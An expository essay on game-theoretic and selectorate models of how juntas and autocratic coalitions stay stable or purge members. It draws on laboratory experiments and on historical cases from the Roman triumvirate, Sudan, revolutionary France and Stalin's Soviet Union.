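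In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, known to everyone, which could represent troops, money or followers. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Those expelled lose their share of the spoils and their vote, so they cannot protect anyone later. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. A member with power 3 in a group whose total power is 12 gets 25%.

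In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019), a randomly chosen member proposes a group that includes himself and holds a majority of the power. The others he named vote in turn. If enough of them accept, everyone outside the proposed group is eliminated and the survivors start again. If not, another member makes a proposal. If every proposal fails, the existing group stays as it is and shares the spoils.

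A group is *stable* if no smaller group within it is both stable and strong enough to expel the rest. Because this definition refers to itself, one has to start with a single ruler, who is stable because nobody is left to expel him, and then check pairs, groups of three, and so on. When members can choose between several stable groups, they prefer the one with the least total power, because it gives each of them the largest share.

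### Working through the examples

If a junta has two members with powers 3 and 4, the stronger holds more than half of the total power, so he can expel the weaker without help, and he does. The same happens in any unequal pair, even one with powers of 50.1 and 49.9. Two members of exactly equal power could not expel each other, but a tie is unlikely to last.

If a third member joins, so that the powers are 3, 4 and 5, nobody holds more than half of the total of 12, but any two members could expel the third. Members 3 and 4, for example, have 7 between them, and expelling member 5 would raise their shares from 25% and 33% to 43% and 57%. But member 4 would then expel member 3, so member 3 refuses. Members 3 and 4 both refuse to join member 5 for the same reason. Every possible plot needs the support of someone who would be expelled next, so all three stay.

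Any three members with unequal power are stable as long as the strongest has less power than the other two combined. The weakest member is therefore more important than he looks, because he keeps the group stable as long as his power is greater than the difference between the other two members' power. In a group whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, for example, if the weakest member's power fell below 1, the strongest could expel both of the others by himself.

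Suppose a fourth member joins, with a power of 7.5. The total is now 19.5, so a group needs more than 9.75 to expel anyone. Any three of the four have enough:

| Possible group | Total power | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 3, 4 and 7.5 | 14.5 | No, because 7.5 is more than half |
| 3, 5 and 7.5 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 4, 5 and 7.5 | 16.5 | Yes |

Members 3, 4 and 5 all do best in the first group, so they expel the strongest man. He would have survived if he had cut his power to between 4 and 5. At 4.5, for example, the stable group with the least total power would have been 3, 4 and 4.5. Those three would have expelled member 5, and the man who disarmed would have received 39% of the spoils instead of nothing. In practice he would have to disarm in a way that his colleagues could see and that he could not quickly undo, which is difficult because a general who sends a division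 home can usually call it back.

The outcome for Tullock's five-man junta is also different. If its members have roughly equal powers of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the three weakest hold 33 of the total 60, which is enough to expel the two strongest, and then they stop. When members have nearly equal power, the stable sizes are one, three, seven and fifteen.

Requiring a larger majority can make some members less safe. Under a two-thirds rule, neither member 4 nor member 5 could expel the other, because member 5 has only 56% of their combined power. Together they hold 75% of the power in the group of three, so they can now expel member 3 without fear that one of them will then expel the other.

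### Impatient members

All of this assumes that members care about what happens after the next purge. If they care only about the present, member 3 takes the 43% on offer. He and member 4 expel member 5, the strongest, and then member 4, the second strongest, expels member 3 and rules alone.

Suppose the group shares out the spoils every year. If member 3 joins the plot, he gets 43% for one year and then nothing. If he refuses, he gets 25% a year for as long as the three stay together. He should refuse if he values each year's income at more than about 42% of the previous year's, as most people do.

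But member 4 may need time before he can turn on his partner. If he needs five years, member 3 enjoys the higher income for all five, and the threshold rises to about 84%. The 13% yearly failure rate of military regimes alone reduces the value of next year's income to 87% of this year's, so an officer who is also old, ill or slightly impatient could easily fall below the threshold and might reasonably join the plot.

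Tullock's claim that juntas almost always shrink to one man therefore holds for members who take whatever they can get now, but patient members stop eliminating one another as soon as they reach a stable group. A junta that expects to fall soon is more likely to behave as Tullock described, so outside pressure on a regime could set its members against one another.

### What people did in the laboratory

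Jandoc and Juarez tested the model on 132 students at the University of Hawaii. The students played in threes, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, usually for a pot of $5, and changed partners between games. If everyone looked ahead, all three would share the pot every time. In the first few games, one player took everything in at least half of the groups. All three players shared the pot in about 30% of the earlier paid games and about 40% of the later ones.

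Short-sightedness explains only part of this. Players with a power of 35 suggested a pair with the weakest player in 73% of their opening proposals. This earned them $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three share, because enough weak players accepted. When a weak player proposed a pair with player 35 and got it, player 35 then took the whole pot 79% of the time. So it is not enough for most members to look ahead, because they can profit by exploiting one who might not.

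Larger stakes may make three-way sharing more likely. More than 60% of groups shared three ways when the last game was worth $50, though a $20 pot had no such effect and there were only a few sessions of each kind. Members of a real junta have much more than $50 at stake and have probably spent years watching how their colleagues treat allies. But the students improved by playing a dozen or so games, and a general who misjudges his first purge may not get the chance to learn from it.

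Some pairs also stayed together. In the later games, when the strongest player recruited the weakest, about 60% of the pairs shared the pot. The model cannot explain this, because the stronger partner gave up money he could have taken.

*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction that greater strength can leave a member worse off. In the experiment, 240 participants in Wuhan, China, played in groups of four. Three players had four votes each, and the fourth had either seven or nine. The strong player needed one partner to form a majority, while the weak players could win without him only if all three united. In one version, the winners decided how to split the prize only after they had joined forces, and a split needed more than two-thirds of their combined votes. A strong player with nine votes could therefore dictate the split to a single partner, but one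 with seven could not.

Strong players with seven votes were on the winning side 93% of the time, but those with nine were only 49% of the time. The two extra votes cut their average share of the prize from 47% to 32%. Letting players send messages first did not remove this disadvantage, and more than half of those who mentioned a split went on to demand more than they had said they would.

In another version, the players agreed on a binding split when they formed the coalition. The disadvantage then disappeared, and strong players with nine votes were on the winning side about 95% of the time. But nearly all winning coalitions were now pairs, which left two weak players with nothing. A promise that a partner can rely on makes it easier to shut out everyone else, which is also the problem with the two-thirds rule.

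### Hidden strength, sudden shifts and surprise

The model's members know one another's power exactly. Egorov and Sonin point out that many models of coalition formation work in the same way without any hidden information, and here the openness is what keeps the peace. Member 3 refuses to plot because he knows that member 4 would beat him. If he secretly had a power of 4.5, he would expect to beat member 4 and would accept. Member 4, who still thinks he is facing a 3, would accept too. Three members can therefore fall to one whenever two of them each believe that they would win the final round. (The hidden power grabs in Svolik's model would encourage this sort of mistake.)

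A purge also shifts power, because whoever takes the troops, money and offices it frees becomes stronger. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* examines a model in which each member's power changes with his share of the spoils. In some cases, the group that members would choose is no longer stable unless there are limits on how much power they can have or which coalitions they can form.

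A shift in power that everyone can foresee is particularly dangerous. Suppose member 5 is about to take over a new security force that will raise his power to 7.5. He would then hold more than half of the total and could expel the other two. The prospect of being the next victim no longer deters member 3 from joining member 4 against him, because member 3 will lose everything after a year either way. He receives 25% for that year if he waits and 43% if he joins member 4 now, so he should join.

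Extra resources can have a similar effect. In a model by Powell, which Egorov and Sonin summarise, an autocrat bargains repeatedly with an opposition while building up his own power. He pays the opposition off in bad times and tries to defeat it by force when resources are plentiful.

The model also leaves out the advantage of surprise. Members make their proposals openly, and the outcome depends on how much power each side has, regardless of who moves first. Real plotters usually try to arrest their colleagues before the colleagues hear about it. If surprise multiplied an attacker's strength by 1.5, Member 5 would count as 7.5 against his two colleagues' combined 7 and could remove them both at once. They know this, so they would have a reason to strike before he does. This *first-strike advantage*, the increase in a member's chance of winning from starting the fight, can break up a group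 that would be stable if everyone moved openly.

The model assumes that members lose almost nothing by expelling a rival, which exaggerates how fragile pairs are. If a fight would be long and its result uncertain, two rivals of similar strength may both prefer to tolerate each other, as Rome's two strongest men did for several years. Egorov and Sonin cite Newson and Trebbi, who argue that many nondemocratic regimes rest on a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another.

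### The second triumvirate, 43 to 30 BC

In November 43 BC, the year after Julius Caesar's murder, three of his supporters took joint control of Rome. They were Mark Antony, Caesar's adopted heir Octavian, and Marcus Lepidus, the weakest of the three. A law gave them sweeping powers for five years, and they used these powers to have many of their opponents killed.

In 42 BC Antony and Octavian defeated Caesar's assassins at Philippi. They then suspected Lepidus of dealing with Sextus Pompey, a rival commander who held Sicily, and took away his provinces, but later let him govern Africa. Antony and Octavian almost went to war in 40 BC, but their soldiers did not want to fight each other. The two made peace, Antony married Octavian's sister, and the three men renewed their powers in 37 BC.

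The next year, Lepidus helped Octavian's forces drive Sextus Pompey out of Sicily and then tried to claim the island for himself. Octavian persuaded Lepidus's legions to change sides and removed him from power but let him live, which left only Octavian and Antony. In 32 BC Octavian had Rome declare war on Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt and Antony's ally. He won the decisive battle at Actium in 31 BC, and Antony killed himself the following year.

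The broad pattern fits the model well. Three men shared power for about seven years, and the remaining two were at war about four years after the third had gone. The model does not explain how Lepidus fell, because Octavian removed him without needing Antony's agreement, which should have been impossible if no member held a majority of the power. Octavian managed it because Lepidus's power lay in soldiers who could choose another commander, so it passed to Octavian almost at once. Antony could do little about this from the east, where his invasion of Parthia was going badly.

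The model also leaves out outside enemies. While Sextus Pompey controlled Sicily and could cut off Rome's grain, Octavian needed help against him. Octavian removed Lepidus within weeks of Pompey's defeat.

### Burhan and Hemedti in Sudan

Sudan's generals overthrew President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, an army general, became head of the new military council, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, became his deputy. Hemedti led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that Bashir had built up partly as a counterweight to the army. After months of protests, the two men agreed to share power with civilian politicians. They removed the civilians in a coup in October 2021, and in April 2023 their forces went to war with each other.

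In the model's terms, the coup turned a group of three into a pair, and the weaker partner should have refused to take part. Hemedti seems to have reached a similar view too late, publicly calling the coup a mistake in February 2023. It is less clear that the civilians were ever a third power. They had no troops, but they could bring crowds onto the streets and had the support of foreign governments whose money Sudan needed. If that influence outweighed the difference in strength between the army and the RSF, removing the civilians endangered whichever man was weaker.

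The immediate quarrel was over a foreseeable shift in power. A deal signed in December 2022 was meant to restore civilian government and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. The merger would have left Hemedti without a force of his own, and Burhan could then have dismissed him like any other officer. Each side accused the other of firing the first shots on 15 April 2023.

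The model is much less useful for explaining what followed. It predicts that the stronger member of a pair will remove the weaker with almost no losses, but neither man was clearly stronger and both had foreign support. The RSF overran most of the capital, Khartoum, early in the war, and the army recaptured the city in the spring of 2025. That October, the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in the western region of Darfur, and its fighters killed large numbers of civilians there. By then the war had driven more than 11 million people from their homes.

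At the end of 2025, Burhan held Khartoum and most of the north and east. Hemedti headed a rival government and held nearly all of Darfur, and the heaviest fighting had moved to the Kordofan region between their territories. Each man had kept his army and part of the country, so their split had neither produced a sole ruler nor removed the whole group from power.

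## Coalition size and the loyalty of supporters

Hemedti could fight Burhan because the RSF's soldiers followed him, but most of a ruler's supporters have no force of their own. If they help a rival take power, nobody can make him keep paying them afterwards. The commitment problem that leads allies to distrust their ruler can therefore also lead them to stay with him.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues built a general theory on this idea, partly to explain why leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery often outlast those who bring peace and prosperity. Their *selectorate theory* describes every government by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the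 selectorate is the electorate, and in a one-party state it may be the members of the party. A 2022 Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, applies the same terms to the Saudi royal family and to the shareholders of a company.

Leaders can reward their coalition of supporters with *private goods*, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to the coalition, or with *public goods*, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. If he spends it all on a public good, every citizen gets a benefit worth $20. With a coalition of ten, he could instead give each supporter $100, which they would prefer, but with a coalition of 100 each would get only $10 and would prefer the public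 good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the coalition has 50 members, so a leader will reward a coalition of a handful of people mainly with private goods.

### What a defector stands to lose

To replace the leader, a challenger has to win over enough of the leader's supporters to break the existing coalition, and he needs a coalition of size W of his own. He can offer to spend the government's entire revenue on his backers in the first year, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them in his coalition after that.

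The leader has already filled his coalition with the people he gets on with best. The challenger will want to do the same, but in the model nobody knows whom he will favour until he is in office. A defector's chance of keeping his place under the new leader is therefore W/S, and his expected loss from defecting is (1 − W/S) times the future value of that place. The resulting attachment to the current leader is known as the *loyalty norm*.

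| | W | S | Chance of keeping a place | Expected loss if the place is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 5 | 20 | 25% | 75 |
| Party state | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 |

The party official has more to fear, but the difference is smaller than the ratios suggest, because the junta member will probably lose his place too.

A simplified version of the model, without public goods or personal ties, shows how much a ruler must pay to keep his supporters loyal. Suppose the government has 100 to spend each year and everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's. A permanent income that starts next year is then worth nine times its yearly amount. If the junta's ruler pays each of his five supporters *x* a year, staying loyal is worth 10*x* to each of them. A challenger can offer each of them 20 in the first year and a one-in-four chance of *x* a year after that, which is worth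 20 + 2.25*x*. The two offers are equal when *x* is about 2.6, so the ruler can keep all five loyal for about 13 a year and spend the other 87 as he likes. In the party state, the same calculation gives a total of about 10 a year.

Patient supporters are cheaper to keep because they give more weight to the income they might lose. If supporters valued next year's income only half as much as this year's, the junta's ruler would have to spend about 57. As in the model of elimination, a ruling group is therefore harder to hold together when its members expect it to fall soon.

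### Supporters who are hard to replace

The ratio W/S gives a defector's chances only if every member of the selectorate is equally useful to a leader, as the model assumes. That assumption is roughly true of a party official who could lose his job to any of several thousand others, but it is often false in a junta. A new ruler will need the support of whoever commands the troops around the capital, and he can't replace that commander if the troops would not obey anyone else.

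Suppose each of the five junta members thinks he has a 90% chance of keeping his place under a new leader. He then risks only 10 by defecting, rather than 75, and the ruler must spend about 53 a year, rather than 13, to keep the five loyal. A small coalition is therefore loyal only if its members are easy to replace. Lepidus, one of Rome's triumvirs, proved replaceable because his legions were willing to change commanders. Burhan could not replace Hemedti in the same way.

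An institution can also have a secure seat in the ruling group even when the person who holds it can easily be replaced. Argentina's army kept its place in the junta until the regime's last months, but the generals who filled that place changed. An officer in this position has little to fear from a new president and a lot to fear from his own service, so he may be loyal to the service rather than to the ruler.

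Rulers cannot always secure loyalty by choosing people who are easier to replace. Liu and co-authors model a dictator who must tolerate threatening lieutenants because they are good at dealing with dangers to the regime. While doing this work, the lieutenants build their own power bases, which can lead to purges, coups or civil war. In selectorate theory's terms, a lieutenant may start out replaceable and become less so the longer he is useful.

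The basic model also leaves out the member who wants the top job himself. Its selectors only choose between the current leader and a challenger who isn't one of them. A junta member who leads a coup expects to become the ruler, so he isn't worried that the next ruler will drop him. The loyalty norm can restrain him only indirectly, by making it harder to recruit others. If he already commands enough troops to act with one or two friends, the norm may not restrain him much.

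Another assumption in the ruler's favour is that his supporters trust him to keep paying them because they are already the people he likes best. Svolik and Magaloni instead base their models on the worry that a ruler will cheat his allies as soon as he safely can. Both could be right at different times. Supporters may feel safe with a ruler who has kept the same people around him for years, but if he starts removing them, those who remain have less reason to think they would be worse off under somebody else.

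### Which rulers should last longest

Leaders do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because their supporters then have a lot to lose and little chance of getting it back. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders would most like an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where almost anyone could in principle join the coalition but very few people do.

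The members of the coalition also want it to be small, but they want a small selectorate as well. A junta leader who founds a mass party or promotes officers from outside the original group makes his colleagues less secure, even if he removes none of them. This may be one reason military rulers who create parties tend to last longer. Magaloni attributed their longer rule to the careers a party can guarantee, whereas in selectorate theory supporters are loyal because they are easy to replace.

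Juntas and monarchies have a small coalition and a small selectorate. Their leaders should need to spend more on their supporters than a ruler who rigs elections, and should therefore be somewhat less secure. In the simplified version, if the junta's selectorate shrinks from 20 people to 10, the yearly cost of keeping supporters loyal rises from 13 to 18.

Monarchies do not fit this well, because they lost their leaders far less often than military regimes did. Something other than W and S must account for most of the gap. One possible explanation is that a junta's members command troops, and another is that a royal family usually has a clearer idea of who will rule next.

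In the formal model, the leader always matches the challenger's best offer and survives, so the model does not predict how long any leader will last. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues base their predictions about tenure on an added informal argument that a ruler who can keep his coalition loyal with little spending has money left over for a crisis. They also expect autocrats and junta leaders to be in most danger early on, because a ruler takes years to settle on his permanent supporters, and until then each supporter has reason to fear being dropped.

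They report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and that those who survive the first few years usually last a long time. McGovern's figures show the same pattern, but this pattern is weak evidence for the theory. Some rulers start in a stronger position, and the weak ones tend to fall first, so the survivors would look safer over time even if nobody's loyalty had changed.

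### Disputes over the evidence

The 2003 book tested the theory on many countries. It concluded that leaders stay in power longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate, and that larger coalitions bring better schools, better health and faster economic growth.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious error in the policy statistics of *The Logic of Political Survival*. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of coalition size from other effects of democracy. The book's method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size, which was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in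 64 of the 70. For example, the book had estimated that living under the largest coalitions rather than the smallest adds nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests on 31 public goods and private benefits, and coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of them. For 25 of the 31, coalition size also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

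This exchange weakened the theory's account of policy but did not refute it. It also left open whether the loyalty norm keeps rulers in office, because both sides were arguing about what governments provide. Another of Clarke and Stone's findings is more relevant to that question. In the book's data, W took only five possible values and S only three, and the correlation between W and W/S was 0.99, which made them the same variable for statistical purposes. Those data could show whether countries with small coalitions differ from countries with large ones, but not whether five supporters out of 20 are less loyal than 1,000 out of a million.

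In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old measure of W with a much finer one. The new measure generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, even among non-democracies alone.

The new measure averages four ratings by country experts. It takes thousands of different values but does not count supporters. Three of the ratings cover the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties and the obstacles to forming a party. The fourth covers how far heredity, the military or a ruling party controls the succession, based on whichever has the most control. A junta that bans parties would therefore score about the same as an absolute monarchy or a one-party state, although their coalitions might number five, 50 and 1,000. This limits the measure's use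 for comparing small ruling groups.

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that W and S describe autocracies well. In their 2015 article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, they argue that it is often unclear who belongs to either group when a country has no effective formal rules for replacing its leader. They also think that poor measurement undermines the book's findings about how long rulers survive, and they call the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. Juntas make membership hard to determine. Nobody in Mali published a list of the officers whose consent a ruler needed, and a ruler might discover that a colonel was essential only after dismissing him.

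In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) criticise selectorate theory's assumption that all supporters want the same things and are interchangeable. They argue that a coalition's composition matters at least as much as its size. The theory predicts that communist states will all resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite rules by repression and does little for general welfare. But China and Vietnam also have narrow elites, and both combined political repression with fast growth and large reductions in poverty.

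Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had by then added the threat of revolution to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, so that a ruler might provide public goods to calm people outside the selectorate. Gallagher and Hanson reply that this version still lumps schools and hospitals together with freedom of speech and assembly. China's rulers have expanded the first while suppressing the second, which a ruler in the model cannot do. The interchangeability problem is more serious for small ruling groups, because the whole calculation of what a defector risks depends on interchangeability.

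### Coups, purges and shrinking coalitions

The basic model has no coups or purges. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) extends it to include coups, mass uprisings and the steps leaders take to prevent them. One of its main results is that when a leader becomes more likely to lose power in one way, he becomes more likely to lose it in others as well. Supporters are loyal because they expect the leader to go on paying them. If a popular uprising makes them doubt that he will keep power, they have less reason to defend him. That makes the uprising more likely to succeed and encourages some supporters to remove him first.

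In Zimbabwe, for example, the loyalty of Robert Mugabe's supporters depended on the income they expected to receive. The economy collapsed, but Mugabe kept paying the army and the political elite, and he stayed in power for 37 years. His supporters turned on him because his health was failing and they feared that his wife would succeed him, according to *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022).

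The extended theory also explains why some members of a coalition might welcome a purge. In a small coalition, those who remain get larger shares of the private goods. In a large one, members would rather see the coalition grow, because the ruler must then spend more to keep them. Members are worst off in coalitions of intermediate size, where many people share the private goods and the ruler still spends little. Coups and changes to the system of government should therefore be more common there. *Coups* (2025), a further extension of the theory, predicts that the danger is greatest near the coalition size that gives members least, which can be small or intermediate.

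In selectorate theory, a ruler's supporters can back a purge if they expect to survive it and receive a larger share. Purges therefore look safer for the survivors than in the model of elimination, where a member protects a rival because he himself might be next. A supporter who is unsure whether he would survive has to weigh the larger share against the chance of losing his place.

The 2022 analysis of unrealized threats tested these ideas on more than 7,000 country-years from over 160 countries, using the new measure of coalition size. The estimates imply that the yearly risk of a coup attempt, successful or not, was about ten percentage points higher for mid-sized coalitions than for the smallest ones. A ruler's illness allows a more direct test of the loyalty mechanism, because a dying ruler cannot promise future income and nobody chooses to fall ill. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*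 (2018) had also used illness this way. In the 2022 estimates, having a leader who would die of a chronic disease within five years raised the risk of a coup by about six percentage points for mid-sized coalitions, but did not raise it for the very smallest. This second result fits the theory poorly, because members of the smallest coalitions depend most on private goods. They may hide the ruler's illness better, or have already agreed on a successor.

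Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then studied how rulers responded to danger by comparing coalition size the year before with coalition size two years after. Coalitions tended to shrink when the estimated risk of a coup was high and to grow when the risk of revolution was high. A coup risk ten points higher was associated with a fall in coalition size of about 4% of the scale. This shrinkage occurred mainly in coalitions of intermediate size. When they allowed the effects to vary with coalition size, coups that actually happened had no consistent effect on it.

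Their explanation is that rulers anticipate trouble and act to prevent it. This would also explain why their model predicts individual coups poorly, since rulers are most likely to prevent the most predictable ones. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the poor predictions cannot count against the theory.

The description of the shrinking coalitions as purges goes further than the data. The measure of coalition size falls when a government bans parties or takes over the election commission, but it may not change when a ruler arrests his defence minister and gives the job to a cousin.

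## Purges and what they cost the rulers who order them

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, counted purges directly by recording which officers lost which posts under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She used the count to test the common assumption that rulers purge when the threat of a coup is high.

Officers who see a purge coming have a reason to strike first, and provoking them is riskiest for a ruler who is already in danger. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours they had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

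Sudduth points out that purges are usually public. Saddam Hussein often announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. This conflicts with Svolik's explanation that rulers weaken their allies in secret.

### When a purge is safe to order

In Sudduth's model, officers decide whether to rebel by comparing their chance of success now with their chance later. Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance today, but the officers expect this to recover to 50% next year. The ruler can purge them until next year's chance is also 20%, and they will accept it because rebelling now would give them no better chance. If a successful coup is worth 80 to them, he can then keep them loyal next year by paying 16 instead of 40. The purge is worthwhile if it costs him less than the 24 he saves.

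If the chance is instead 50% now and 20% next year, the officers rebel at once even if he leaves them alone. So a ruler purges while the present threat is low because he expects a greater one later.

Sudduth argues that a ruler can purge more safely soon after taking power in a coup. The coup shows that he had enough armed support to bring down the last ruler, so officers with doubts keep quiet. As the months pass, they can infer less from the coup about who still supports him. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, soon dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry had him executed.

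Her data cover 3,200 years of individual leaders' rule, 320 of which included a purge. She counted it as a purge when a ruler dismissed or demoted military officers, or civilians who ran the security forces, for political reasons. She left out sackings for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had fought against the ruler's own coup.

Rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to be overthrown in one during roughly their first three years. They were also more likely to purge during roughly their first six years. Other rulers faced their highest risk of a coup at the start of their rule and purged least then. Purges were also more common, and reached higher ranks, when a ruler's risk of a coup was below the usual level for his country.

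Sudduth had to estimate that risk from factors such as national income, military spending and time in office. She also counted the removal of suspected plotters as purges, so many rulers in her data were reacting to a threat of some kind. Sudduth may therefore be right about when rulers purge, and the older view may still explain why they do it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that coalitions shrink when the risk of a coup is high. This appears to conflict with her result, but their measure can miss the removal of generals. Timoneda and co-authors found that rulers gain personal power after failed coups, which fits her result better because a failed coup also leaves a ruler's opponents weak for a while.

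In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) found that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, whose connections give them bargaining power.

### The French Terror, March to July 1794

In early 1794 the National Convention, an elected assembly, ruled revolutionary France through the twelve-member Committee of Public Safety, whose powers it renewed every month. Maximilien Robespierre was the committee's best-known member, but he needed other deputies' votes to keep his place.

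On 4 March the journalist Jacques Hébert and his allies, who had a following among Parisian militants, called for an insurrection, but few people responded. The committee had the Hébertists arrested about ten days later, and they were guillotined on 24 March. Sudduth would expect this timing, because the failed call had just shown how weak the Hébertists were.

Georges Danton and his friends wanted to relax the Terror, and some members of the committee wanted him dead. Robespierre hesitated before agreeing. After police arrested Danton on the night of 30 March, the deputy Louis Legendre asked the Convention to hear Danton in person. Robespierre replied that anyone who trembled at that moment was guilty. Legendre backed down, the Convention approved the arrests, and Danton was executed on 5 April.

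A law of 10 June denied defendants a lawyer and limited the court to acquittal or death. Deputies worried that it would also let the committee put them on trial without the Convention's consent. They voted the next day to keep the consent requirement, but Robespierre and his ally Georges Couthon made them withdraw the vote. Over the next seven weeks, the revolutionary court in Paris sent more than 1,300 people to the guillotine. Meanwhile, a French victory at Fleurus on 26 June made the military emergency a weaker excuse for the killing.

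After quarrelling with several colleagues, Robespierre stayed away from the Convention for weeks. On 26 July he returned to denounce a conspiracy that he said included deputies and members of the governing committees. When deputies asked him to name the conspirators, he refused. The next day, 9 Thermidor in the revolutionary calendar, they shouted him down and voted to arrest him and his closest allies. The city government of Paris freed the prisoners, but few of its supporters stayed to defend them, and the Convention's forces recaptured them that night. The Convention had Robespierre and 21 others guillotined on 28 July.

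When the committee had Danton arrested, each of the other deputies could hope to survive by keeping quiet. In July, Robespierre refused to name the deputies he was accusing, so a large part of the assembly lost that hope at once. He also gave his opponents a night to organise. The deputies met in one room, where a frightened man could wait to hear others shout before joining in. The earlier purges had also weakened Robespierre's support, since some of the militants who might have fought for him had been followers of Hébert.

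Thermidor ended the rule of Robespierre's faction but did not remove everyone who shared responsibility for the Terror. The Convention governed for another 15 months. Lazare Carnot, who had sat on the Committee of Public Safety and signed the order for Danton's arrest, then joined France's next executive, the Directory.

### Stalin's terror, 1936 to 1938

Stalin had driven his main opponents out of the leadership by the end of 1929, so the victims of his first show trial, in August 1936, were no longer a serious threat. Zinoviev and Kamenev confessed to invented crimes, and the state executed them. In September Stalin replaced Genrikh Yagoda, the head of the secret police, with Nikolai Yezhov, a party official who then purged the police.

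Stalin turned to the army in the spring of 1937. In May he moved Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy head of the defence ministry, to a provincial command, and the police arrested him within two weeks. A secret court tried Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders on 11 June, and all eight were executed by the next morning. Of the eight senior officers among the judges, four had been shot by the end of 1938, one had died in custody and one had killed himself.

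Members of the party's Central Committee had also approved the expulsion of colleagues. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the committee's 139 full and candidate members elected in 1934. Most of the terror's victims were ordinary people. Police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Yezhov lost his post in November 1938, and the state executed him in 1940.

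No one in the elite managed to overthrow Stalin as the Convention had overthrown Robespierre. The police usually arrested people before they could meet, and informers made it dangerous even to discuss resistance. Sudduth assumes that only a ruler who already controls the police can kill on this scale, and Stalin had taken control of them before he purged the generals. The terror is therefore better evidence of what a nearly unchallengeable ruler can do than of how a weaker one could reach that position.

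Stalin's purge of the Red Army killed three of its five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders. Losses among lower-ranking officers were smaller than historians once believed. About 34,000 officers lost their posts in 1937 and 1938, but some 11,600 had returned by 1940, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who became one of the most successful Soviet commanders of the Second World War. The historian Roger Reese has put permanent losses at less than a tenth of the officer corps in each of the two years, whereas older estimates ran as high as half.

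Historians disagree about how much Stalin's purge of the Red Army contributed to the disaster of 1941, when Germany invaded and captured about three million Soviet soldiers in six months. The purge had killed many of the army's most experienced commanders and taught the survivors that initiative was dangerous. The army had also performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939 to 1940. But it had roughly tripled in size since 1938, so it would have been short of trained officers anyway. And in August 1939, with the purge barely over, Georgy Zhukov had won a decisive victory over Japanese forces in Mongolia.

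Stalin's refusal to believe that Germany was about to attack may have mattered as much as the quality of his officers, but the terror probably affected that refusal too. Several heads of military intelligence had been shot, and their successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on warnings of an invasion but dismissed many of them as disinformation.

The purges thus helped to protect Stalin from his colleagues but made his state more vulnerable to Germany. He survived both dangers and died in office in 1953. His case and Robespierre's are too few and too different to show how purges usually turn out. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) reports that a military purge in the previous three years lowers the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. The benefit is fairly small, and some of it may arise because rulers tend to purge when they are already fairly safe.

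### Why insecure rulers choose worse advisers

An able adviser can tell when a ruler is in danger, so he also knows when he would gain by changing sides. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin used this idea to explain why dictators often surround themselves with mediocre people. A less able adviser is unsure whether the ruler's enemies will win, and stays loyal because he is afraid of backing the wrong side.

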